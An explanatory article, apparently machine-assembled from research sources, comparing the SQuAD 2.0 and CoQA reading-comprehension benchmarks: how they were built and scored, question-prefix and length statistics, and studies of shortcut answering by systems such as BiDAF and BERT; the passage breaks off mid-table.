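# What question-type and answer-type statistics show about a reading-comprehension benchmark: SQuAD 2.0 and CoQA

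## What the two benchmarks ask and how they are scored

Researchers use a reading-comprehension benchmark, a collection of passages with questions and reference answers supplied by people, to measure how well a computer system answers questions about a text. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) is one of the most widely used. Version 2.0 came out in 2018, the same year another Stanford team released CoQA, the Conversational Question Answering challenge. SQuAD 2.0 consists of separate questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and many of the questions can't be answered from the paragraph. CoQA consists of conversations in which one person asks another questions about a story or an article.

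SQuAD 2.0 and CoQA differ in how their questions begin, how long the questions are, and how many have no answer, take "yes" or "no", or have an answer copied from the passage. These statistics make up a dataset's profile. They are easy to collect, and they matter because a benchmark score is an average over questions. If half the questions have the same correct answer, a system that has learned only to give that answer still gets half the points.

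### An item from each dataset

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) illustrates SQuAD 2.0 with a passage from Wikipedia's article on the Endangered Species Act. The passage lists some older conservation measures: a bird conservation act of 1929, a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The passage gives the treaty's year and purpose but not its name, so the correct response is to abstain, which means replying that the passage gives no answer. A system that merely looks for the name of a law close to the date will probably return "Bald Eagle Protection Act", which the question's writer marked as plausible but wrong.

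When a SQuAD question has an answer, that answer is always a span, a continuous stretch of words from the passage. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), the paper on the first version, gives the example "What causes precipitation to fall?" The passage describes water vapor that "falls under gravity", and the answer is "gravity".

*CoQA* (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018) gives an example on its first page about Jessica, who is turning 80. Her granddaughter Annie, her daughter Melanie and Melanie's husband Josh are coming to visit. The questioner first asks "Who had a birthday?" (Jessica), then "How old would she be?" (80) and "Did she plan to have any visitors?" (yes). The fourth question is "How many?" (three), and the fifth is "Who?" (Annie, Melanie and Josh). To answer the fifth question, a reader must have followed the earlier ones.

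*A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2020) writes the standard task as *a* = *f*(*p*, *q*), where a system *f* takes a passage *p* and a question *q* and returns an answer *a*. SQuAD fits this form directly. In CoQA, the system also receives every earlier question with its human answer, so a wrong answer from the system does not affect the input for later questions.

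Only two of the five answers about Jessica, "Jessica" and "80", are spans of the passage. The words "yes" and "three" do not appear in it, and the three visitors' names are not next to each other. An extractive system selects a start and an end in the passage and returns the words between them, so it cannot answer "three" unless its designers add fixed extra answers. A generative system composes its answer word by word and can produce anything, including words unrelated to the passage.

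### How the workers wrote the questions

Most of the regularities in the two profiles go back to instructions that somebody gave to paid crowdworkers.

For the first SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues sampled 536 articles from the 10,000 highest-ranked pages of English Wikipedia and split them into 23,215 paragraphs, discarding any shorter than 500 characters. Workers had about four minutes per paragraph to write up to five questions. They answered each question by highlighting the shortest piece of text that answered it, so every answer is a span of the paragraph. The instructions urged workers to use their own words, and the interface disabled copying and pasting, because a question that repeats a sentence of the passage is easy to answer by matching words. The workers produced 107,785 questions with answers. Other workers then supplied at least two more answers to each question in the development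 set, which is used to tune a system, and the test set, which is used for its final score.

SQuAD 2.0 keeps the answerable questions of SQuAD 1.1, apart from some that a quality filter removed, and adds 53,775 unanswerable ones about the same paragraphs. Rajpurkar and colleagues showed workers a paragraph and its existing questions, and asked them to write up to five questions that the paragraph could not answer. Each question had to mention people, places or things in the paragraph and have a plausible wrong answer there, which the worker highlighted. The tutorial also showed workers how to write such a question by editing an existing one. In "What is decentralization according to the United Nations Development Programme?", it replaced the UN agency with "the local government", which the passage mentions but does not credit with a definition.

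A worker who follows this procedure writes an unanswerable question with the same opening words as an answerable one, about the same length, and most of the same vocabulary. This similarity is intentional and stops a system from spotting unanswerable questions by their topic, or by the absence of any suitable name or date in the passage. Because the new questions resemble the old ones so closely, a count of first words in SQuAD 2.0 still largely reflects what workers wrote in 2016.

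SQuAD 2.0's training set has 442 articles, but only 285 of them have unanswerable questions. The team removed articles without such questions from the development and test sets, so about half of the questions there are unanswerable, compared with a third in training.

Reddy and colleagues built CoQA by pairing workers online for live conversations about a passage both could see. One worker asked questions and the other answered them. The passages came from children's stories, literature, school English exams, news, Wikipedia, Reddit and science texts, with the Reddit and science passages used only for testing. The team picked passages with several characters or events, because a conversation about a passage with a single topic tends to stay on that topic. The dataset has about 8,000 conversations containing 127,000 turns, each made up of a question and its answer.

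When a questioner typed a word that occurred in the passage, the interface displayed a warning and asked for an alternative. Answerers, by contrast, were encouraged to reuse the passage's words, to keep the number of possible wordings small enough for a program to score. The answerer highlighted a supporting span, the software copied it into the answer box, and the answerer edited the copy into a natural reply. Reddy and colleagues found at least one edit in 78% of answers, though they counted even a changed capital letter or an added full stop. If the passage held no answer, the answerer wrote "unknown" and highlighted nothing.

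The questioner's screen also showed a list of tips, including to build on previous questions and to vary them by asking simple, tricky, yes/no, counting, comparison, and ranking questions, as well as questions whose answer is unknown. CoQA's mix of questions is therefore somewhat different from what two people would produce when discussing a text without tips. Some of its yes/no questions are probably there because of the tips.

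### Exact match and F1

SQuAD uses two scores, both from 0 to 100. Exact match is the percentage of questions on which the system's answer matches a reference answer word for word. F1 gives partial credit for words shared with a reference answer. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

To compute F1 for one question, treat each answer as a bag of words and count the words they share. Precision is that count divided by the number of words in the system's answer; recall is the count divided by the number of words in the reference. Then

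F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the reference is "the heavy ax" and the system returns "ax". Scoring ignores articles, so the reference has two words. Precision is 1, since the system's only word is correct, and recall is 1/2, since the system returned one of the two reference words. F1 is 2 × 1 × 1/2 divided by 3/2, which is 2/3, or 67 out of 100. Exact match is 0. The words come from a CoQA item in which the answerer highlighted "the heavy ax" and shortened it to "an ax". If an extractive system returned the whole highlighted phrase and the reference was "an ax", precision would be 1/2, recall would be 1, and F1 would again be 67.

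F1 measures only shared words, so a wrong answer can still get a fairly high score. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the right answer is "a cat in the garden" and the system returns "a dog in the garden". Without the articles, each has three words, and they share "in" and "garden", so precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3. Leaving the adjective out of a two-word answer would give the same F1. This weakness matters less on short answers, which are the norm in both datasets, because a wrong short answer usually shares no words with the right one and scores 0.

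Unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 allow no partial credit. Abstaining scores 100 on that question and any other response scores 0, on both measures.

The two datasets also treat multiple reference answers differently. SQuAD compares the system's answer with each human answer and keeps the best score. CoQA has four human answers per test question. Its scoring program leaves out each one in turn, takes the system's best F1 against the remaining three, and averages the four results. This makes the comparison with people fair, because a human answer can only be scored against the other three, and a system that could match any of four would have an advantage. If a system's answer matches one person's exactly and shares no words with the other three, it gets 100 under SQuAD's rule but 75 under CoQA's, because the matching answer is left out once. If two people gave the matching answer, at least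 one of them is always included, so the system gets 100 under CoQA's rule too.

CoQA uses only F1 because Reddy and colleagues considered exact match a poor fit for free-form answers, which people write in their own words. When asked whether Jenny liked her new room, one person wrote "yes" and another wrote "she loved it". Both answers are right, but they score 0 against each other because they share no words.

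The constant-answer score for a reply is what a system would score by giving that reply to every question. On SQuAD 2.0, 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions are unanswerable, so a system that always abstains scores 48.9 without reading the passages. On CoQA, a system that always answers "yes" scores roughly the share of questions whose reference answer is "yes", since the word hardly overlaps with other answers. Constant-answer scores convert a benchmark's answer-type statistics into points, and published results are hard to judge without them. For example, a score of 60 on SQuAD 2.0 is about 11 points higher than the score for always abstaining.

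### Human scores and the leaderboards

The published human scores are 86.9 exact match and 89.5 F1 on SQuAD 2.0, and 88.8 F1 on CoQA, but they measure slightly different things. For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and scored the majority answer, so 89.5 is the F1 of several crowdworkers' combined judgment. CoQA's 88.8 comes from comparing each person's answers with the others'. The workers who supplied CoQA's extra answers saw the original answer after each question, then tried to guess the original answer to the next question. In a pilot, this raised human F1 by 5.4 points, so part of the 88.8 reflects practice at predicting another person's wording.

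Systems passed the human scores on the two benchmarks within nine days of each other. Stanford University's SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard lists the first entry above the human scores on 20 March 2019, with 87.147 exact match and 89.474 F1. It was an ensemble (several models with combined outputs) built on BERT, a language model that Google had released the previous autumn. Its F1 was 0.022 points above the human score, which is equivalent to about two of the 8,862 questions. The leaderboard on Stanford NLP's *CoQA* page lists an ensemble that reached 89.4 on 29 March 2019. The better of the two systems that the CoQA team had entered in August 2018 scored 65.1.

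After that, scores level off. The best SQuAD 2.0 result, 90.939 exact match and 93.214 F1, dates from June 2021. It was still the best in May 2024, when the newest entries were from September 2023 and scored well below it. CoQA's record of 90.7 dates from September 2019, and a second team tied it in April 2020. As of April 2026, the newest entry on the CoQA leaderboard was from May 2020.

A system that scores "above human" on SQuAD has outscored hourly-paid workers who spent about a minute on each question. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built four new test sets for SQuAD and recruited a stronger human baseline, which matched or exceeded the systems on passages from Wikipedia, the source of SQuAD's own passages. The systems' F1 fell by an average of 3.8 points on *New York Times* passages, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. The same team found no sign that years of submissions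 had overfitted systems to the original test set, so the leaderboard scores are sound as measures of performance on SQuAD.

Today researchers use both datasets mostly as quick checks on language models in development. *MoME* (2026) and *SMELT* (2026), two September papers on new model designs, use the same suite of 22 tasks, which includes SQuAD and CoQA. *Byte Language Models* (2026), from October, includes both in a table of scores by model size, where CoQA scores rise from about 68 for the smallest models to about 82 for the largest. Researchers also still study SQuAD 2.0 itself. *SAGE-QA* (2026), from November, is about how to evaluate answers on it.

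Scores from such suites are not comparable with leaderboard scores, because developers run the tests themselves with their own prompts and scoring. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, lists 94.5 on SQuAD and 74.1 on CoQA for its 32-billion-parameter base model when the model writes its own answers, and 98.2 and 96.4 when it picks from a list of options. On CoQA, Google's Gemma 3 27B scores 12.4 when writing answers and 95.8 when picking them. Picking is easier than writing, but hardly by 83 points, and much of that gap probably comes from how Gemma words its answers.

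## First words of questions: mostly "what" in SQuAD, many kinds in CoQA

The opening words of a question, its prefix, usually show what kind of answer it needs, such as a person for "who" or a time for "when". To compare datasets by prefix, researchers take the first three words of every question, count how often each sequence occurs, and draw the frequent ones as a chart of nested rings. The inner ring has a sector for each first word, sized by that word's share of the questions. The second ring divides each sector by second word, and the outer ring divides it again by third word. For example, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" counts towards the sectors for "what", "what was" and "what was the".

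Reddy and colleagues drew one such chart for SQuAD 2.0 and one for CoQA. "What" fills nearly half of the SQuAD chart. CoQA's questions begin in many different ways, and its chart has large sectors for "did", "was", "is", "does" and "and". Reddy and colleagues report that these five openings are absent from SQuAD.

That is a slight exaggeration. Dzendzik, Vogel and Foster (2021), in *English Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, counted first words in the public training and development questions of both datasets:

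| First word | SQuAD 2.0 | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| what | 46.0% | 29.7% |
| who, whose | 9.9% | 14.7% |
| when | 6.1% | 4.1% |
| where | 3.6% | 6.6% |
| which | 4.3% | 1.6% |
| why | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| how many, how much, how old | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| how (all others) | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| did, is, was and other yes/no openings | 1.0% | 20.7% |
| anything else | 18.7% | 9.9% |

One percent of SQuAD 2.0 is about 1,400 questions, too few to show up as a sector in the chart. Yes/no openings are rare in SQuAD because a span of text can seldom serve as a "yes" or a "no". In CoQA, a system that always answers "yes" earns points on many yes/no questions. "And" is missing from the SQuAD chart because a question that starts with "and" continues an earlier one, and SQuAD's questions stand alone.

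Nearly a fifth of SQuAD 2.0's questions start with none of the listed words. Some have the question word later in the sentence, such as "On what date was the record low temperature in Fresno?" and "Kurt Debus was appointed what position for the Launch Operations Center?" Both are "what" questions, so the real share of "what" questions is somewhat above 46%.

"What" opens a slightly larger share of the unanswerable questions than of the answerable ones. It opens 43.4% of the questions in SQuAD 1.1, which are all answerable, and 46.0% of those in SQuAD 2.0. About a third of the SQuAD 2.0 questions in this count are unanswerable, so the rise implies that "what" opens roughly 51% of the unanswerable ones. A "what" question is then unanswerable about 37% of the time, compared with 33% for questions in general. This difference is too small to help a system much.

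"What" is the most common first word in SQuAD, as it is in many other datasets. Dzendzik and colleagues surveyed 60 English datasets and found that "what" comes first most often in most of those with ordinary questions, including CoQA. In some, such as DREAM and CosmosQA, it opens more than half of the questions. The exceptions are mostly datasets with a narrow purpose or source. "How many", "how much" and "how old" open 60.4% of the questions in DROP, "which" opens 56.5% in ReClor, a set of graduate and law school admission questions, and "who" opens 39.5% in DuoRC, which is about film plots. In almost every dataset, few questions begin with "why".

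The survey's pooled figures are a poor basis for comparison, though. Of all 6.8 million questions, only 22% begin with "what" and 33% have yes/no openings, but about two-thirds of those yes/no questions come from emrQA, a dataset about clinical records.

### What a first word gives away

A system can answer a question from its first word alone if the passage contains only one thing of the right type. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from SQuAD: "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" The first sentence of the passage, which comes from Wikipedia's article on the film *Spectre*, states that hackers targeted Sony Pictures Entertainment in November 2014 and released details of confidential e-mails. The passage contains no other date. A system that received only the word "When" returned "November 2014",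 the same answer it gave to the full question.

If the passage had mentioned other dates, the system would have needed a second clue to pick the right one. It could have chosen the date closest to the question's words, because "Hackers", "Sony" and "Pictures" all occur in the sentence with the correct date.

*Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) discusses the SQuAD question "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage gives dates for two palaces and the church, each in brackets after the building's name. "When" narrows the choice to these three date ranges, and the church's name picks out 1688–1692. A reader needs both clues but doesn't have to understand that the passage is about a building boom.

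Weissenborn and colleagues built a small neural system around these two clues. It works in three steps:

1. It reads the expected answer type from the question. This is normally the question word, but after "what" or "which" it is the next noun phrase, so "what year did" gives "year".
2. It considers every span of up to ten words in the passage and gives each a type score, for how well the span and its neighbouring words fit the expected type, and a context score, for how many words from the question stand within 5, 10 and 20 words on either side.
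3. It adds the two scores and returns the span with the highest total.

The system reached 56.2 F1 on SQuAD 1.1's development set, ahead of the 51.0 that Rajpurkar and colleagues reported for their much more elaborate baseline in 2016. The same team's FastQA, which also considers word order, scored 77.1 on the test set, close to the best systems of the time. FastQA isn't forced to follow the two clues, answer type and nearby words, but it seems to have learned to. Weissenborn and colleagues checked some of its answers by hand and found that these clues accounted for 44 of 50 correct answers and 35 of 55 errors. Asked "What religion did the Yuan discourage, to support Buddhism?", FastQA returned "Tibetan", from a phrase about Tibetan Buddhism, when the answer was Taoism.

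Sugawara and colleagues measured how much of SQuAD 1.1 is open to these shortcuts. For 76.3% of the questions, the answer is in the sentence that shares the most words with the question. The neural model BiDAF scored 80.6 F1 on those questions and 66.4 on the rest. Its score fell to 45.2 on the hard subset, the 15.7% of questions for which neither the question's first few words nor the most similar sentence reveals the answer.

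### Systems that see only part of the question

Sugawara and colleagues tested how well a system can answer questions when it sees only their first words. They trained BiDAF on whole questions, then tested it on the first four, two or one words. They did the same on eleven other datasets, using a different model for the multiple-choice ones. The table shows some of the results. Scores are F1, except on RACE and MCScript, where they are accuracy and random guessing would score 25% and 50%, respectively.

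| Dataset | Full question | 4 words | 2 words | 1 word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 77.2 | 44.6 | 25.0 | 14.9 |
| NewsQA | 56.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 23.8 |
| TriviaQA | 49.3 | 25.0 | 18.5 | 12.5 |
| QAngaroo | 49.3 | 49.1 | 48.0 | 47.5 |
| RACE | 42.7 | 38.4 | 37.7 | 36.4 |
| MCScript | 75.5 | 73.7 | 71.1 | 70.9 |

BiDAF needs more of the question on SQuAD than on most of these datasets. Given only the first word, it keeps about a fifth of its score on SQuAD, two-fifths on NewsQA and nearly all of it on QAngaroo. QAngaroo's "questions" are database entries such as "country_of_citizenship Henry VI of England", whose first item fully states the answer type. The score of 44.6 with the first four words of a SQuAD question is high partly because four words are a third of an average question and often include a noun or a name, so it reflects more than the question word.

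Not all of the 14.9 for one word is due to that word, since a system can score some points without any question by choosing a likely-looking span. In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) tested a large version of BERT with everything deleted from the question except words like "who" and "how", and then with the whole question deleted. On SQuAD 1.1, BERT scored 15.2 with the question word and 12.0 without any question, so the question word added about 3 points. On CoQA, it scored 20.1 and 6.7, a difference of more than 13.

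Question words help more on CoQA, even though its questions open in more varied ways. One likely reason is that some CoQA questions are just "Who?" or "Why?", so this test leaves them unchanged. BERT's input for CoQA also included the previous question and answer, which may have helped it interpret a bare "Who?".

All of these scores probably underestimate how well systems can answer from question prefixes, because the systems were trained on complete questions and saw shortened ones only in the test. In 2019, Sugawara and colleagues scrambled the words of SQuAD 1.1's passages and found that BERT trained on the original passages scored 35.9, while a copy trained on scrambled passages scored 68.0. They did not train a copy on shortened questions.

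SQuAD 2.0 complicates the picture, because abstaining earns points. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, ran a smaller BERT on its development set and got these F1 scores:

| Input | F1 |
|---|---|
| Full question | 75.6 |
| First half | 36.4 |
| First word | 22.8 |
| No words | 49.5 |

In this experiment on SQuAD 2.0, BERT scored 49.5 with no question and 22.8 with only the question's first word. The 49.5 is mostly credit for abstaining, since always abstaining would score 50.1 on the development set. Even if all 22.8 points came from abstaining correctly, BERT must still have answered more than half of the unanswerable questions when given the first word. A single "who" or "when" was apparently enough to make it answer with a person or a date. The 22.8 therefore doesn't measure what the first word contributes, because adding that word lowered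 the score by about 27 points.

The no-words column also affects how to interpret Sen and Saffari's other results. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, BERT scored 32.7 with no words and 50.3 with one, so the first word helped a great deal. On TriviaQA, it scored 30.4 with no words and 31.8 with one. Sen and Saffari note that BERT lost only 46% of its TriviaQA score when questions were cut to one word, whereas BiDAF had lost 75%, and suggest that BERT may have overfitted more. But BERT kept nearly as much of its score with no words, so the comparison is weak evidence of how it uses first words.

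Success on a shortened question can also be hard to interpret. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave language models that reason in writing before they answer only the answer options of multiple-choice items, without the questions. The written reasoning raised accuracy in about half of these cases, and it often showed the model working out what the missing question was. Balepur and colleagues conclude that success on partial input isn't always a flaw. A person who saw only the word "When" above the Sony passage would also answer "November 2014", and that wouldn't be a failure to read. The shortened tests do show that some items can't distinguish a system that understands the question from one that looks for a date.

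### Returning the first person or date in the passage

Sen and Saffari also tried answering questions without a trained question-answering system. They used spaCy, a program that labels names, dates and places in text, and returned the first item of the type that the question's first word suggests: a person for "who", a date for "when", a location for "where", and an organization, event or work of art for "what". This scored 30.0 on SQuAD 2.0. A simpler version that always returned the first person in the passage scored 26.7.

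Both results look impressive next to BERT's 75.6, but finding the right person can explain only a small part of the second. Rajpurkar and colleagues report that 12.9% of the answers in SQuAD 1.1's development set are persons. Half of the SQuAD 2.0 development questions are answerable, so a method that always found the right person would earn about 6.5 points from them, plus a little partial credit for overlapping words. Around 20 of the 26.7 points must therefore come from unanswerable questions. Sen and Saffari do not state what their program returned when a passage had no person in it, but presumably it returned nothing, and the scoring counted this as abstaining.

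The same check works for the score of 30.0. "Who", "when" and "where" open 19.8% of SQuAD 1.1's questions, and 15.3% of its answers are named entities other than people and places, which are roughly the answers the rule for "what" could find. Even if the method got all of these right, it would answer only 35% of the answerable questions correctly, for about 17.5 points, so at least 12 of its 30 points must come from unanswerable questions.

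The true number is probably higher. The program has rules for only four opening words, and about 30% of the unanswerable questions open with something else, such as "how" or "which". If the program returned nothing for those, it gained about 15 points without looking at the passage, and its F1 on answerable questions alone would be below 30. Matching a type to the first suitable name answers some SQuAD questions, but far fewer than 30.0 out of 75.6 suggests.

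### What first words leave out

"What" is the most common first word of questions in both datasets, but it is a poor guide to the type of answer. *Extending the Scope of Out-of-Domain* (Lyu, Foster and Graham, 2022) used a trained classifier to sort SQuAD 1.1's questions by meaning. In the training set, 11.4% ask for a location, three times the share that begin with "where". Another 24.5% ask for a number or date, twice the share that begin with "when", "how many", "how much" or "how old". Many of the location, number and date questions that don't begin with those words begin with "what", such as one that starts "What year did Nintendo announce". "What" questions can also ask for a person, a thing, or a description, as in "What are suspects blamed for?"

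These types matter for training. Lyu and colleagues trained separate copies of BERT on questions of a single type, with up to 8,000 examples each, and tested every copy on all five types. Each copy learned mainly to answer its own type. For instance, extra examples of other types did little to improve answers to questions about numbers. A developer who wants to know whether training on SQuAD will teach a system to find dates therefore needs the share of questions that ask for dates. The 6% figure for questions that begin with "when" seriously underestimates that share.

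Weissenborn and colleagues partly solved this problem by also looking at the next noun. *Learning how to Forget* (August 2026), a paper on language models that handle very long texts, uses the same rule in a tool that extracts short answers from model output. The tool infers the answer type from the question word and, after "what" or "which", from the noun that follows. It still puts some questions, such as "What is X's occupation?", in a category called "other".

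Even a detailed count of first words doesn't measure how hard it is to get from the passage to the answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled 192 SQuAD questions by the reasoning they require, and several of their examples begin with "what". To answer "What is the Rankine cycle sometimes called?", a reader only needs to know that "called" and "referred to as" mean the same thing. To answer "What collection does the V&A Theatre & Performance galleries hold?", a reader has to connect two sentences, because the one with the answer refers to the galleries only as "they". Only 13.6% of the labelled questions required more than one sentence.

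CoQA's questions with yes/no openings vary as much in how directly the text answers them. "Did the wild dog approach?" is a simple paraphrase of a sentence in which the dog "drew cautiously closer". To answer "Was he loud and boisterous?", the reader has to make an inference from the only evidence, which is that he put his feet down as softly as a cat.

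## Question length: CoQA's short questions and the conversation behind them

Reddy and colleagues counted an average of 5.5 words per question in CoQA and 10.1 in SQuAD 2.0. CoQA's passages are longer, at 271 words against 117. A one-word question such as "Who?" can be understood in CoQA because earlier turns of the conversation supply the rest of its meaning.

Such averages depend on whether punctuation is counted and on the number of questions used in the calculation. Many programs count tokens, which include punctuation marks as well as words. Counting the question mark doubles the length of "Who?" and raises the average to about 6.5 for CoQA and about 11.1 for SQuAD. *Quizbowl* (2019), a paper on trivia competitions, lists 988,000 tokens and 100,000 questions for the first SQuAD, or 9.9 tokens per question. Dividing by the exact count of 107,785 questions gives 9.2.

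TriviaQA's questions, which come from trivia enthusiasts, average 12.7 tokens, calculated from the totals in *Quizbowl*. *Semantic Caching of Contextual Summaries for Efficient Question-Answering with Language Models* (2025) gives 13 words, *Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019) gives 14, and Sen and Saffari give 15. Sampling probably explains part of the disagreement, since the figure of 13 comes from only 398 questions. A difference of a word or two between papers therefore means little, but the gap between CoQA and SQuAD is much larger.

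### Length and difficulty

Question length doesn't show how hard a dataset is. Sen and Saffari trained the same version of BERT on five datasets and reported average lengths for each. The table adds CoQA, using lengths from Reddy and colleagues and a BERT score from *Learn to Resolve Conversational Dependency* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021). Lengths are in words.

| Dataset | Question | Passage | Answer | BERT's F1 |
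|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 5.5 | 271 | 2.7 | 78.3 |
| QuAC | 7 | 395 | 14 | 33.3 |
| NewsQA | 8 | 709 | 4 | 60.1 |
| Natural Questions | 9 | 96 | 4 | 73.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 10 | 120 | 3 | 75.6 |
| TriviaQA | 15 | 746 | 2 | 58.7 |

From QuAC down to SQuAD 2.0, longer questions go with higher scores, but TriviaQA has the longest questions and the second-lowest score, and CoQA has the shortest questions and the highest score. A plausible reason for the pattern from QuAC to SQuAD 2.0 is that a longer question gives a system more words to look for in the passage. Sen and Saffari found that more of their five models answered a question correctly when more of its words occurred in the passage.

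Other differences between the datasets matter more. QuAC (Question Answering in Context) consists of conversations, like CoQA, but Sen and Saffari removed the earlier turns. Kim and colleagues gave BERT the previous turn and got 61.5 on QuAC instead of 33.3. Their set-up differed in other ways, so the previous turn may not account for all 28 points. The passages in NewsQA (a set of questions about CNN articles) and TriviaQA are more than 700 words long and contain many more wrong spans to choose from.

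Even passage length is an unreliable guide to difficulty. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) had workers write 4,340 multiple-choice questions about passages from seven sources. Passage length had a correlation of 0.01 with difficulty, measured as the gap between human and model accuracy. That result may not hold for SQuAD or TriviaQA, because an extractive system has more spans to consider in a longer passage, while a multiple-choice question has four options regardless of passage length.

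### What the earlier turns supply

A short question gives a system few words to match. Weissenborn and colleagues' simple system used two clues, the answer type and the words in the question. "Where?" gives the answer type but no words to look for.

Reddy and colleagues illustrate this with a news story about the 2013 election for governor of Virginia. The first question is what the candidates are running for, and the second is "Where?" The passage mentions both Virginia and Richmond, the city where the Republican candidate will give his concession speech. Only the first question makes it clear that the answer is Virginia. Two later questions are "Who is his opponent?" and "What party does he belong to?" "His" means the Democrat, Terry McAuliffe. His opponent is Ken Cuccinelli, and "he" in the next question means Cuccinelli, so a reader who still has McAuliffe in mind gets that question wrong.

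Linguists call the link between a pronoun and the thing it stands for coreference, and the omission of words that a listener can fill in ellipsis. Reddy and colleagues labelled 150 questions from CoQA's development set by how they depend on the conversation:

- 30.5% stand alone, such as "What is IFL?"
- 49.7% contain an explicit marker such as "he", "she" or "it". One example is "What was his name?", which follows an answer about a puppy.
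- 19.8% depend on earlier turns without any such marker. For example, "Where?" follows a question about when a politician will take office.

The sample has only 150 questions, so each percentage has a margin of error of six to eight points. Still, roughly 70% of CoQA's questions seem to rely on something outside their own wording.

Such questions need more words when they are rewritten to stand alone. Kim and colleagues give an example from QuAC in which a human rewriter turned the five-word "Was the film a success?" into the eight-word "Was Montgomery Clift's film Red River a success?" In a CoQA conversation about the US dollar, "And a cent?" follows "What is a mill?" and means "What is a cent?"

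### Hiding the conversation from people and systems

Reddy and colleagues tested how much people need the earlier turns by asking them to answer 300 questions of one or two words with different amounts of history. They also varied the history given to their own systems, but tested those on all the development questions. Their best system was Augmented DrQA, an extractive system with "yes" and "no" added as possible answers. All scores are F1.

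| Earlier turns shown | People, 300 short questions | Augmented DrQA, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| none | 19.9 | 62.7 |
| 1 | 79.8 | 66.8 |
| 2 | 85.3 | 67.2 |
| all | 86.4 | 64.5 |

Without the conversation history, people scored 66.5 points lower. One earlier turn was enough to recover 90% of that loss, and two turns recovered 98%. Augmented DrQA without the history scored only 4.5 points below its best.

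Reddy and colleagues chose very short questions because they were likely to depend on the conversation history, and this choice explains much of the contrast. If Augmented DrQA also lost 66.5 points on questions of one or two words and nothing on the rest, its overall loss of 4.5 points would mean that 6.8% of CoQA's questions are that short. Reddy and colleagues don't report the true share, but 6.8% would be plausible for a dataset whose questions average 5.5 words.

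That can't be the whole explanation, since about 70% of the questions rely on earlier turns in some way, and the loss averages only about 6.5 points across them. Many of them are probably still fairly easy to guess. "What party does he belong to?" narrows the answer to two parties even if "he" could be either candidate, so a guess is right half the time. Guessing also works fairly well on yes/no questions. And if a story has only one male character, a system doesn't need the conversation to work out who "he" is.

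Augmented DrQA also used the conversation history poorly. Its score fell from 67.2 to 64.5 when it got every earlier turn instead of two, even though it lost no information. People did slightly better with the full history. The 4.5 points therefore measure how much a 2018 system gained from the conversation, and a better system might gain much more.

Yatskar (2018), in *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, ran a similar test with BiDAF++, an extended version of BiDAF that marks the previous answers in the passage. On CoQA, it scored 63.4 without history, 67.6 with two previous turns and 69.2 with three. Gupta, Rawat and Yu (2020), in the review *Conversational Machine Comprehension*, report that several systems, including BiDAF++, use only the last two turns because a third lowers their scores, but Yatskar's CoQA results show a gain from the third turn. The best number of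 turns seems to depend on the system and on how it receives them.

Reddy and colleagues also scored their systems on the 150 labelled questions. Augmented DrQA got 70.9 on questions that stand alone, 63.4 on those with a pronoun or similar marker, and 70.6 on those that depend on history without a marker. A second system, which added a text generator to DrQA, got 58.8, 66.7 and 65.3 on the same groups. Augmented DrQA therefore did best on the stand-alone questions, where the second system did worst. The groups contain only about 46, 75 and 30 questions, so these differences are weak evidence about how either system handles coreference.

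### Questions that follow the passage

CoQA's questioners, who could see the passage, tended to work through it from beginning to end. Reddy and colleagues divided each passage into ten equal parts and tracked which part supported each answer. Early questions mostly concerned the first parts, and the focus moved to later parts as the conversation went on. Consecutive questions usually concerned the same part or neighbouring ones.

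A system can use this order only if it receives some history, because otherwise it can't determine how far the conversation has got. The order helps explain why adding one earlier turn improves scores so much, since the last answer shows roughly where to look for the next. Some of the gains from history on CoQA may therefore come from searching near the previous answer rather than from understanding the conversation, such as working out what "he" refers to. Chiang, Ye and Chen (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Content Understanding in Conversational Question Answering*, trained and tested systems under altered conditions to see whether they use the conversation's content. They concluded that both CoQA and QuAC have "potential hazards" as tests of this.

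QuAC's conversations are less orderly because its questioners saw only the title and a short introduction, and had to discover the rest by asking. Yatskar compared the two datasets on 50 random passages from each. In CoQA, 72.0% of questions ask for more detail about the current topic and 21.6% move to a new one. In QuAC, the figures are 55.3% and 35.4%. Questions that return to an earlier topic are rare in both, at 2.9% in CoQA and 5.6% in QuAC. This fits the human experiment, in which people rarely needed more than the last two turns. (Gupta and colleagues put CoQA's requests for detail at about 60%. They may have confused this figure with another of Yatskar's, for the share of sentences that a conversation covers.)

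CoQA conversations cover 63.3% of the sentences in a passage, compared with 28.4% in QuAC. Much of that difference arises because CoQA has more questions on shorter passages, with about 15 questions per 271-word passage, compared with about 7 per 395-word passage in QuAC. QuAC's questioners also ran out of specific things to ask more often. Kim and colleagues put "Anything else?" questions at 11% in QuAC and, from a hand count of 106 questions, about 3% in CoQA.

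### When the history contains the system's own answers

All of these tests use the human answers as history. In real use, a system has only its own earlier answers, and some of them are wrong. Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, measured the difference for four systems on QuAC:

| System | F1 with human answers as history | F1 with its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2 | 54.6 |
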